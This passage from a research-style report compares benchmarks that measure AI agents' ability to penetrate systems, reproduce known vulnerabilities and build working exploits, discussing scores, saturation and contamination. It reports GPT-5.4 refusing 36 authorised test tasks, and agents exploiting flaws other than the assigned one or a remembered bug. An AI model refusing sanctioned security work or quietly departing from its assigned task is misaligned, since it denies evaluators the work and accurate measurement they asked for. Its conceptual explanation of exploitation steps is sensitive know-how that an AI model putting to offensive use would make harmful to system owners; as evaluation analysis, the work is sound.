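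*PentestAgent* (2024) uses a similar set of targets, taken from Hack The Box and VulHub, a collection of vulnerable containers separate from the similarly named VulnHub. He et al. list its success rate as 74.2% on 67 targets. Sanz-Gómez et al. describe their own basic set of 23 challenges, drawn partly from VulHub, as saturated, but they mean only that the best models can solve most of them.

AutoPenBench scores have also risen, but it is unclear by how much. He and colleagues report 72.72% for xOffense, a system whose developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on penetration-testing data. That score could mean 24 of all 33 tasks or 8 of the 11 CVE tasks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) mentions a fine-tuned open model, probably the same one, that completed nearly 80% of sub-tasks. There seems to be no published AutoPenBench score for a leading 2026 model, so the evidence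 does not establish that the benchmark is saturated. A 2026 frontier model would probably do very well, because every CVE task has a ready-made exploit.

### XBOW's web set

In July 2024, the security company XBOW announced that its agent, which later worked on live bug-bounty programmes, had solved 85% of 104 new web tasks (XBOW, 2024). According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), outside penetration-testing firms wrote the tasks so that XBOW could compare its agent with professional testers. Each task is a small web application with a flag. Most take only one to three steps, and the agent rarely has to take over the operating system, so the tasks are closer to jeopardy puzzles than to whole machines.

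The July result is valuable because the tasks were new, which rules out contamination. XBOW released the set that November (Waisman, 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks*), so contamination can't be ruled out in the same way for later results.

Scores on the public set vary with the harness. In 2026, Deng and colleagues tested five existing agents, which solved 27% to 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89% over three runs, with a best of 91%. XBOW's score of 85% in 2024 was far above what the public agents achieved with GPT-4o, a model of that period. Outsiders can't easily find out why, because XBOW's agent is a commercial product.

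Several vendors claim to have solved all or nearly all of the set. Shannon's *benchmark results* report 100 of 104 solved, but the agent could read the source code. redpick's *XBOW CTF Lab* reports all 104 in March 2026, but this total combines successes from more than one session, with the last 16 solved on a single later date. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* also reports all 104, with no access to source code. These companies are selling or promoting the tools they tested, and no one has independently confirmed their results.

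They may not have run the same tasks either. Shannon used a version with hints removed, which suggests that the original contains some. When 0sec (2026) tried to build all 104 tasks from XBOW's original files in April 2026, 39 failed because outside software they depend on had moved or disappeared. Someone who downloads the original set and repairs nothing can therefore solve at most 65 of the 104 tasks, or 62.5%. A higher score requires a repaired copy or one built earlier, and the repairs may have changed the tasks.

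XBOW's set is probably close to saturated, but published research has not shown this. In PentestGPT v2, Opus 4.5 scored 91%, GPT-5.2 85% and Gemini 3 Pro 79%, so the set still distinguished the best of those models from the weakest. If the vendors' claims are right, it no longer distinguishes the best agents from each other.

### Walkthroughs, intended paths and missing defenders

Most of the machines in these benchmarks have public walkthroughs. Deng and colleagues kept walkthroughs out of the reference library they gave PentestGPT v2, but couldn't remove them from the models' training data. They also entered the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a Hack The Box season from May to August 2025. The season had 13 new machines whose solutions stayed private until it ended. The agent took control of 10 machines: all eight rated easy or medium and two of the three rated hard. It failed on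 both machines rated insane. It ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants.

The agent solved 10 new machines and 12 old ones, which is weak evidence that memorised walkthroughs matter much. The new set includes two machines rated insane, while the old set has none. Without those two, the agent solved 10 of 11 new machines. It also used an older model in the live season. The result is a clear advance on 2023, when the original PentestGPT solved 4 of 10 active Hack The Box machines with a person typing the commands.

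The single intended path is a bigger problem for predicting how agents would perform in real attacks. As in a CTF task, the builder has guaranteed a way in, and an agent can rely on this when deciding whether to keep trying. Real networks may also contain fake services meant to mislead intruders, and Deng and colleagues concede that their agent couldn't tell such a trap from a real weakness. These machine sets have no defenders either, and defenses can make a large difference. In PACEbench, a benchmark with simulated networks, every agent scored zero on tasks with a web firewall, according to He and colleagues.

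### CTFExplorer and dead ends

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of these gaps by putting 40 vulnerable web services on the same virtual machine. The services come from existing contests and collections, including NYU CTF Bench and Hack The Box. The agent receives no description of them. It scans the machine, and the harness then sends a team of short-lived agents to each service. Each agent passes its findings to the next, and after three failures another model suggests a change of direction. If repeated attempts find nothing serious, the harness marks the service as a dead end and moves on.

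All six models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro found the most correct flags, 11 of 40, and submitted two wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro found eight and GPT-5.2 seven, both without submitting a wrong flag. Claude Opus 4.5 found seven and submitted one wrong flag, although Rani and colleagues credit it with perfect precision in their text. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5 found five each. Four of the models worked through all 40 services, so most of their failures came from giving up on a service rather than running out of time to try it.

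Rani and colleagues also report exploration efficiency, the share of explored targets that an agent solves. They give Gemini 64.5%, far ahead of the rest, but Gemini solved 11 of the 40 targets it explored, which is 27.5%. It still leads on the corrected figure, but by a much smaller margin.

It is unclear how much the crowded machine contributed to these low scores, because Rani and colleagues did not run the same 40 tasks one at a time for comparison. The tasks may simply be difficult. The models also had little need to set priorities, because the harness queued every service and gave each its own budget. Every service contains a flag, so each "dead end" is a solvable task that the agent abandoned. A test with some properly secured services would show whether agents can recognise when there is nothing to find.

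In a small extra test with two scenarios, some services were on an internal network that the agent could reach only through a machine it had already broken into. The best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, captured two of the five flags, and the others captured one.

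## Reproducing known vulnerabilities

In AutoPenBench, an agent that recognised a known flaw could load a ready-made exploit for it. Two later benchmarks instead require the agent to write its own attack on a flaw that has already been fixed. CVE-Bench, from March 2025, covers web applications, and CyberGym, from June 2025, covers programs written in C and C++. The best models solved a small minority of the tasks in each at launch and more than 80% within about a year.

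Public reports often describe a vulnerability without including an input that triggers it. Defenders who want to test whether a system is exposed, and attackers who want to exploit unpatched systems, then have to work out the input themselves.

### How a fixed bug becomes a task

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned fixed bugs into 1,507 tasks through a largely automatic process. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it misbehave. OSS-Fuzz adds checks called sanitizers to each program, which stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. The service keeps the input that triggered the bug and reruns it on later versions until it no longer triggers the bug.

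Wang and colleagues searched the last day of changes before that point for the one that fixed the bug. This gave them the fix and the code just before and after it. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the programmer's note on the fix as a short description of the vulnerability, typically about two dozen words on the flaw's location, type and cause. The researchers dropped bugs whose notes were vague or covered several fixes. They also reran the original input on both versions to confirm the bug, and removed near-duplicates.

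The agent receives the description, the old source code and a runnable copy of the old program. It can submit an input, see how the program responds and try again. The median task has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines. In one example, the description named a function that mishandles a block of data that is too short when reading an image format. GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, found a sample image among the project's own tests and built a malformed one. The first attempt failed, but after a small change the file crashed the program.

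An input counts as a success if it triggers a sanitizer crash in the old version but not in the patched one. Large programs contain many bugs, so a crash in the old version alone would not show that the agent had reproduced the right one. If the patch fixed only part of the vulnerability, a correct input may crash both versions, and the agent gets no credit.

CyberGym has four levels, and the agent gets more information at each.

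| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The old source code |
| 1 | Also the description |
| 2 | Also a record of where in the code the original input caused the crash |
| 3 | Also the fix and the patched source code |

Level 1 is the standard test, and nearly all published scores use it. Level 3 resembles a common real attack, in which someone studies a newly released fix to find the flaw it repaired, then targets systems that haven't installed it. At launch, GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at Level 0 and about 9% at Level 1, and it scored much higher at Levels 2 and 3.

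### CVE-Bench from launch to retirement

Sanitizers are of little use for most web vulnerabilities, because exploiting one, for example to log in as administrator without permission, usually doesn't crash the site. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks for the effects of an attack. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals: taking the site offline, reading files on the server, creating a file there, reading the database, changing it, logging in as administrator, raising an ordinary user's privileges, or making the server contact a forbidden address. A grading program running alongside the application checks for each of these.

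The benchmark has 40 tasks. All use CVEs in free, open-source web applications, and nearly all of these CVEs date from six weeks in May and June 2024. Each is rated critical, which means a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues built a working attack for every task to prove that it could be solved. Building each one typically took 5 to 24 hours, including setting up the application.

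CVE-Bench doesn't compare the application with a patched version, so an agent can succeed through a flaw other than the listed one. Zhu and colleagues report that the agent AutoGPT received a description of a flaw in a payroll system but got in through an easier one in the login form. This makes a success on CVE-Bench weaker evidence than a success on CyberGym that an agent reproduced a particular vulnerability, although the easier flaw would be just as useful to a real attacker.

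Evaluators can run the benchmark with or without the public description of the vulnerability, which Zhu and colleagues call the "one-day" and "zero-day" settings. "Zero-day" is a little misleading, because the flaw is already public and a newer model may have read about it in training.

Published figures for the launch scores conflict. Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o, with 30 rounds per attempt and five attempts per task. Their abstract gives a best result of 13%, which their introduction attributes to five attempts with a description. Their results section gives 13% without a description and 25% with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that revise themselves as they work, lists the original results as 8% without a description and 7% with one, apparently for one attempt, and 10% and 12.5%, apparently for five. The lower figures seem more reliable, since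 12.5% is five tasks out of 40 and rounds to the 13% in the abstract.

On those lower figures, the description made almost no difference. This may be partly because agents without it could look for something easier, as Zhu and colleagues found AutoGPT did. Tools mattered too. One agent could use sqlmap, which automatically finds and exploits a common type of database flaw, and reading the database accounted for 68% of its successes without a description.

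OpenAI began using CVE-Bench in November 2025, in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company's security experts considered the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, so OpenAI used the benchmark to measure consistency, meaning whether a model can exploit easy flaws repeatedly without mistakes that might expose the attack. OpenAI scored single attempts, gave the model no description or source code, and made it probe each application from outside. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much better than earlier models, which OpenAI attributed to its ability to keep working after its memory filled up. The model still made too many mistakes to meet OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability.

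OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex and gives 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI averaged the results of three runs per task. It ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the other six to its own infrastructure. Depending on how those six would have gone, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the whole benchmark could be anywhere from about 77% to 92%.

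The 3-point gap between the two models is about three attempts out of 102, well within sampling error. OpenAI nevertheless described the newer model as slightly more consistent and called this a potential indicator of High capability. It had better evidence from its simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex eight. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench, so scores were no longer rising with each release.

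OpenAI retired the benchmark as saturated in September 2026, after ten months of use (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The public benchmarks that replaced it include SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in large programs, and ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits.

The saturation applies to an old version of CVE-Bench. OpenAI was still using version 1.0 in March 2026, although an audit had found problems with how that version judged success. According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.0 fixed these problems, and version 2.1.0 replaced one goal, uploading a file to the server, with another, running code on it. Running code is usually harder. A model that scores 90% on version 1.0 might therefore score lower on the current version, 2.1.0, and OpenAI's decision doesn't show that this version is saturated.

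### CyberGym's rise from 18% to 86%

When CyberGym launched, Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on it. The best on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks, while models specialised for software engineering solved 2% or less. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

Running a model on all 1,507 tasks cost about $3,000, even without extended reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore also provide a random subset of 300 tasks, which they used to test the effect of extended reasoning. It raised GPT-5's score on the subset from 7.7% to 22.0%. The 22.0%, often treated as the launch record, isn't directly comparable with the 17.9%, because the tasks were different and the setting was more expensive. The standard error of a given score is also more than twice as large on the subset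 as on the full set.

| Model | Level 1 score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, no extended reasoning | 17.9% | full set |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% | subset of 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | full set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | full set |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | full set |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | unconfirmed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | unconfirmed |

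Anthropic published the scores for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The last three scores come from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, which covers OpenAI's June 2026 release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for authorised security work.

The improvement up to April 2026 is too large for chance to explain, and it extends to the harder tasks. At launch, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved only about 10% of the tasks in which the original crashing input was longer than 100 bytes. Programs that take longer inputs usually have a more complicated file format, which the agent has to get right before it can reach the flaw. These tasks make up 65.7% of the benchmark. Mythos Preview must have solved at least about 74% of them to reach 83% overall, even if it solved every task with a shorter input.

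After April, scores rose much more slowly. Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, scored less than a point higher than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5-Cyber led Mythos 5 by 1.8 points. If the scores are treated as independent samples, that lead is about 1.4 standard errors if both companies ran the full set and about 0.6 if they ran the subset. Neither difference in scores is good evidence that one model reproduces bugs better than the other.

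Memorisation might explain some of the rise. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both groups (11.9% and 12.5%). GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the second figure represents eight successes out of 142, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The newest bug in CyberGym dates from April 2025, and models released in 2026 have probably trained on later data, so nobody can repeat the comparison for them without adding newer bugs.

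### Is Level 1 saturated below 100%?

The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies had claimed scores above 90% by August 2026. It argues that Level 1 is already saturated because some of the remaining failures are not the agent's fault. It attributes these to limits imposed by the harness, mismatches in the crash reports, inputs that triggered a different bug, and tasks whose description, fix and reference answer didn't agree. In its view, the difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark more than security skill.

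Faults of this kind are plausible in a benchmark built largely by software, but depthfirst doesn't say how many tasks have them. It also has a commercial interest in the question, since it has built its own evaluation and plans to publish the method. Nobody else seems to have published a count either. The best available evidence is in Wang and colleagues' own paper, which is useful partly because they had an interest in showing that their benchmark was sound.

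In a manual check of 300 tasks, the filter for good descriptions was 96% precise. If 4% of the tasks it kept therefore have poor descriptions, about 60 of the 1,507 are affected, with a range of roughly 35 to 100 from sampling error. The highest possible score would then be around 96% if no agent could solve any of those tasks. It might be higher in practice, since an agent can sometimes find the flaw with a poor description or none at all.

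Incomplete fixes can also cause wrong failures. Wang and colleagues found 18 such fixes, only because the agents' inputs happened to expose them, and replaced each patched version with the first one that fully fixed the bug. The agents of 2025 failed most of the tasks, so they may have missed other incomplete fixes that a stronger agent would expose.

The paper also confirms that agents can trigger the wrong bug. In the launch tests, 759 inputs crashed the patched version, and most of these probably hit a flaw other than the intended one. Of the 759, 35 also crashed the newest version, and Wang and colleagues traced them to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. At Level 1 the agent sees only how the unpatched version responds, so it can find a real bug, see the crash and stop without knowing that it has failed to reproduce the target. Such a failure is hardly a sign of weak security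 skills.

These findings support depthfirst's claim that the ceiling is below 100%, but suggest it is in the mid-90s rather than the mid-80s. The companies' own claims also suggest a higher ceiling, because if a system really has solved more than 90% of the tasks, fewer than 10% can be unsolvable. The June 2026 scores of 82% to 86% could therefore probably have risen by close to ten points. At that time, CyberGym was closer to stagnated than saturated, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms. "Saturated" is a better description if the claims above 90% hold up.

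Those claims need outside confirmation. He et al. point out that a pass-or-fail score can't show whether an agent has become more skilled or has only adapted to one test environment, and CyberGym's tasks have been public since 2025. Grading faults are also easy to miss. OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro's public grader for one system card before noticing that the grader often couldn't correctly identify the cause of a crash, which artificially limited scores.

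Comparing which tasks different systems fail would help to settle whether the unsolved tasks are broken or just hard. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different harnesses, the four together solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Each harness therefore missed many tasks that could be solved. If the leading systems of 2026 nearly all fail on the same 60 or 70 tasks, those tasks are probably broken, and a person could check them in a few weeks. If they fail on different tasks, systems can still improve on the benchmark.

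### Finding unknown flaws and gaining control

The Level 1 description removes much of the difficulty of security research, because the agent knows that a flaw exists, what kind it is and roughly where to look. A researcher examining new software knows none of this and has to decide when to give up. CVE-Bench without a description is closer to that situation, but the agent still knows that every application has at least one critical flaw.

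Wang and colleagues tested this harder skill separately by giving agents the current code of 431 open-source projects with no description, as at Level 0, and asking them to find any flaw. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed zero-days, and GPT-4.1 caused 16, which led to seven. The two models had four zero-days in common. Because GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known bugs, Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability, but two models are too few to establish that. Models scoring below 25% at reproduction could already find some new bugs, so a low score on CyberGym doesn't rule out danger.

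Both benchmarks also cover a limited range of bugs. Every bug in CyberGym is a memory error that a fuzzer had already found by trying random inputs. The benchmark contains no logic errors, such as checking the wrong person's permissions, and no weak cryptography. CVE-Bench includes logic errors but covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less important for judging overall cyber risk than flaws in operating systems.

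*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor from the same research group, covers more of the work that security teams do. The agent has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then repair the code. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, with a median of about 613,000 lines of code. Grading a repair is harder than checking for a crash, because deleting the faulty feature would also stop the crash. The benchmark therefore needs tests of whether the rest of the program still works, and its developers describe preparing enough of them as a significant challenge.

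A successful CyberGym input is only a proof of concept, not a working exploit. The sanitizer stops the program at the first memory error it detects, even one too small to crash an ordinary copy. CVE-Bench requires a real effect on the target, but producing that effect through a web flaw often takes only a few correctly formed requests.

Scores fall sharply when models must write working exploits rather than just reproduce bugs. Machine Heart reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber reproduced 85.6% of the bugs in CyberGym but scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 scored 26% on ExploitGym, more than 13 points behind GPT-5.5-Cyber, compared with a gap of about 4 points on CyberGym.

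## Turning a known bug into a working exploit

When a malformed input crashes a program, it has usually only made the program read or write memory in the wrong place. To take control, an attacker has to choose what the program reads or writes, and where. Normally, the attacker first turns the bug into a reliable way to read memory that the program should keep private, uses this to learn where important data is stored, gains the ability to change that data, and finally makes the program run the attacker's own instructions. Security researchers call the partial abilities, such as reading private memory or changing data, primitives. A mistake at any step usually crashes the program again.

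Modern software also has defences against these steps. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places code and data at new locations on each run, so the attacker has to discover the addresses first. A stack canary is a secret value in memory that the program checks to detect whether nearby memory has been overwritten. The heap sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, is meant to confine damage to one region of memory.

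*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work can separate a crash from an exploit. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a five-line script that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary version. The agent worked out the underlying mistake, found a variant that read memory past the end of an object, extended this to reading any memory in the process, and then ran a command on the target. When the researchers switched ASLR and the browser sandboxes back on, the agent could no longer run a command on the target.

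By spring 2026, the best models could reproduce most of the bugs in CyberGym, so producing a crash was no longer much of a test. Two new benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, tested whether models could take control of the target.

### All-or-nothing scoring in ExploitGym

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The ordinary programs come mainly from CyberGym. Wang, Schiller and colleagues rebuilt them without sanitizers because sanitizers would have made exploitation impossible.

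The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. Producing such an input is the whole task in CyberGym. The agent must then attack a separate copy of the program and read a flag that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. If it succeeds, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. An agent that gets full access to the program's memory but never runs its own code scores zero.

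In the main experiment, each model had one two-hour attempt per task, with the defences off. The researchers then reran the successful tasks with the standard defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Using the intended bug | Also solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
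| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's official score was therefore 17.5%, and GPT-5.5's was 13.4%. Much of that gap arises because the judge did not count flags captured through a bug other than the assigned one, which excluded 90 of GPT-5.5's flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's. In these cases, the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned bug was unusable and searched the program for others.

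The strict score makes sense for comparing models on the same task, or for a defender who wants to know how serious a particular bug is. The number of flags is arguably better for estimating danger, because a real attacker can use any bug that works. The two models were nearly level by that count, at 25% and 23%.

The judge seems reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. A GPT-5.5 judge matched all of their labels, while a Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched 56 and wrongly approved the other two attempts. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview. At the error rate in the hand-labelled sample, it would have wrongly approved about five of the 157 successes, too few to change the models' ranking. Some of the paper's authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic authors designed the benchmark.

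The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. With the defences on, Mythos Preview's 45 successes were 5% of the benchmark. The 5% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers didn't retry tasks a model had already failed.

The models differed most on kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one. Everything running on a machine shares the kernel's memory, which makes the layout hard to predict. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and it is hard to tell from a crash what went wrong.

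Low scores are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, but it spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with the older model's 67. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often concluded early that a bug could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though OpenAI had switched off its external safety filters for the experiment.

The two-hour limit also held back some models more than others. Given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours.

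The highest possible score is unknown because the benchmark doesn't include a reference exploit for every task, and some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. Across all runs, including the six-hour ones, the models together solved 239 tasks, or 27%.

### OpenAI's higher scores on ExploitGym

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark with 869 tasks: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel. The gap between the two models is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's score also means that at least two-fifths of the tasks are solvable.

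These scores can't be compared directly with the 17.5% and 13.4% in the paper, because OpenAI limited the number of tokens but not the time, while the researchers stopped every attempt after two hours. Such differences can change scores considerably. GPT-5.5 scored 26% in June 2026, a figure that Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* also reports. That is almost twice its score in the paper, and the increase for the same model is about as large as Astra's lead over Sol.

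Astra's lead over OpenAI's earlier models also depends on which one is the baseline. GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June, so if the settings were similar, Astra beat OpenAI's previous best result by only about 3 points. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the September run whether the defences were on, which matters a lot because they stopped many exploits in the original experiment.

### Partial credit in ExploitBench

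*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit, much as AutoPenBench does for milestones. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities and checks each one separately. The benchmark has 41 known vulnerabilities, all in V8, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for each.

The agent receives a description of the bug and the code change that fixed it. It attacks V8 running outside a full browser, but with its standard defences on. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per bug and up to 300 turns per run. They did not set a time limit because it would favour models whose providers serve them faster.

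The benchmark checks every capability without an AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read any memory, for example, the grading program hides a random number and checks whether the exploit can retrieve it. The exploit has to pass three times, with a different memory layout each time, which rules out lucky guesses and memory addresses copied from an earlier run.

For each model and stage, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the model reached at least one capability at that stage in any of its three runs.

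| Stage | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the bug | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Control memory inside the V8 sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Learn addresses or control memory outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program or run code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Mythos Preview ran its own code on all 18 bugs in its last row. In the standard setup, GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one bug but could not run code. It ran code on that bug when Lee and Brumley replaced their harness with OpenAI's Codex. None of the other seven publicly available models ran code on any bug in any setup.

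The sandbox was the main barrier for the better public models. They could often corrupt memory inside it but almost never got out. Their runs ended with very different numbers of turns left, so a shortage of turns doesn't seem to be the main reason they failed to escape. These models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact program format for browsers, and worst on flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript while it runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on both types.

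Lee and Brumley changed the harness to remind models to submit partial work and keep going, with mixed results. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview ran code on 16 bugs, down from 18. These changes are small compared with the gap between Mythos Preview and every public model at the last stage. Mythos Preview also cost more, at about $204 per run compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

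Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44% of ExploitBench's bugs but solved only 9% of ExploitGym's V8 tasks with the defences on. ExploitBench supplies the fix and allows three runs, while ExploitGym withholds it and counts one attempt. The bugs also differ, because ExploitGym includes many that automatic tools found, and these tend to be less useful to an attacker than the ones people report. A claim about how well a model exploits V8 would therefore be misleading unless it gave the test conditions.

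For its system card, OpenAI reported a measure called Cap Percent. Each bug i gets a count cᵢ of the capabilities that the model showed in any of five attempts, and the score is the average over all N bugs:

Cap Percent = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ/16

A model that uses a bug to run its own code gets credit for all 16 capabilities on that bug, even if it never showed some of them. Suppose a model is credited with 16, 8 and 4 capabilities on three bugs. Its Cap Percent is the average of 100%, 50% and 25%, which is 58%. It has a full exploit for only one of the three bugs, or 33%.

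Partial credit helps track progress, but it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The first three stages contain nine of the 16 capabilities, so a model that achieved all nine on every bug but never escaped the sandbox would score 56% without producing a working exploit.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Lee and Brumley had published the benchmark less than four months earlier.

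### Contamination and the newer bugs

OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old vulnerabilities inflated the ExploitBench scores. In one task it describes, Astra received the description and fix for a V8 bug catalogued in 2023 but failed to build a working exploit with it. Astra then recalled a different V8 bug, catalogued in 2024, and used that to run its code.

This is an unusual form of contamination because the model didn't need to have seen the task's solution. An old, vulnerable version of V8 also contains other bugs that people discovered later, and the model may have read about any of them. ExploitBench's check for code execution doesn't depend on which bug the agent used, while ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject exploits that use a different bug from the assigned one. Exploiting a known bug in outdated software is still a real skill, and attackers would use it too, but the task was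 designed to test a different skill.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 bugs, all disclosed from June to August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. In the launch announcement, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributed Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reported that Sol scored 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. On September 22, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card that lists Astra's score as 31.5%, without explaining the difference.

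Astra's scores of 100% and 39.0% use different metrics, so the difference between them does not show how much of the 100% came from memory. The 100% is a Cap Percent, based on the best of five attempts, while the 39.0% is a rate of full exploits.

Partial credit doesn't explain any of Astra's drop, because a model can only reach a Cap Percent of 100% by running code on all 41 bugs. The number of attempts may explain much of it. The scores of 39.0%, 11.5% and 5.5% look like averages over repeated attempts, and ten attempts per bug would fit all three. If OpenAI had counted the best of several attempts on each of the 20 bugs, every score would be a multiple of 5%.

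If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every bug, it would solve

1 − 0.61⁵ = 92%

of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on the same eight bugs and always failed on the rest, five attempts would raise its score hardly at all. The figure on the new set that is comparable with 100% could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 92%.

The new tasks may also be harder. They involve official Chrome releases as well as V8, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 bugs may not allow an attacker to run code. The gap therefore combines the effects of contamination, fewer chances, a different target and possibly impossible tasks. The comparison is even less informative for GPT-5.6 Sol because its 78.5% on the old set includes an unknown amount of partial credit.

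Astra's use of the remembered bug is good evidence that contamination affected one task. No one has published a count of how many of the other 40 were affected. Measuring the overall effect would require running Astra on old and new bugs with the same target and number of attempts, and rejecting exploits that used the wrong bug.

The new set is better evidence about how the models compare with each other. Astra leads Sol by 27.5 points, or by 20 using the lower figure for Astra. Those gaps are about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors if each bug counts as a single pass or fail, which overstates the noise. In its exploits, Astra also used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have learned about from public reports.

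### Privately written programs in SRE-Bench

Newer bugs stop being new within months, and models then train on them. Another way to avoid contamination is to write new software for the test, as SRE-Bench's developers did for reverse engineering. According to *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), their programs average about 17,000 lines of code, and some include custom protections against analysis. Attackers often have to reverse-engineer a program before they can exploit it when its source code is secret, but the benchmark doesn't require an exploit.

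Astra fully solved 88.0% of the 262 tasks in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With four attempts, it solved 99.2%, or all but two. Memorised solutions can't explain this result, so Astra's lead over Sol doesn't come only from having read about more old bugs. The size of the lead is less certain than 262 tasks would suggest, because the tasks are versions of only 19 original programs, with an average of about 14 versions each.

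OpenAI reported a score of 12.5% on SRE-Bench for Claude Opus 5, which scored 70% on ExploitBench. SRE-Bench had also found that models good at security work with source code are not necessarily good at analysing compiled programs. But OpenAI was testing a competitor's model, and refusals or a poorly suited harness could have lowered the SRE-Bench score.

### The grading fault in SEC-bench Pro

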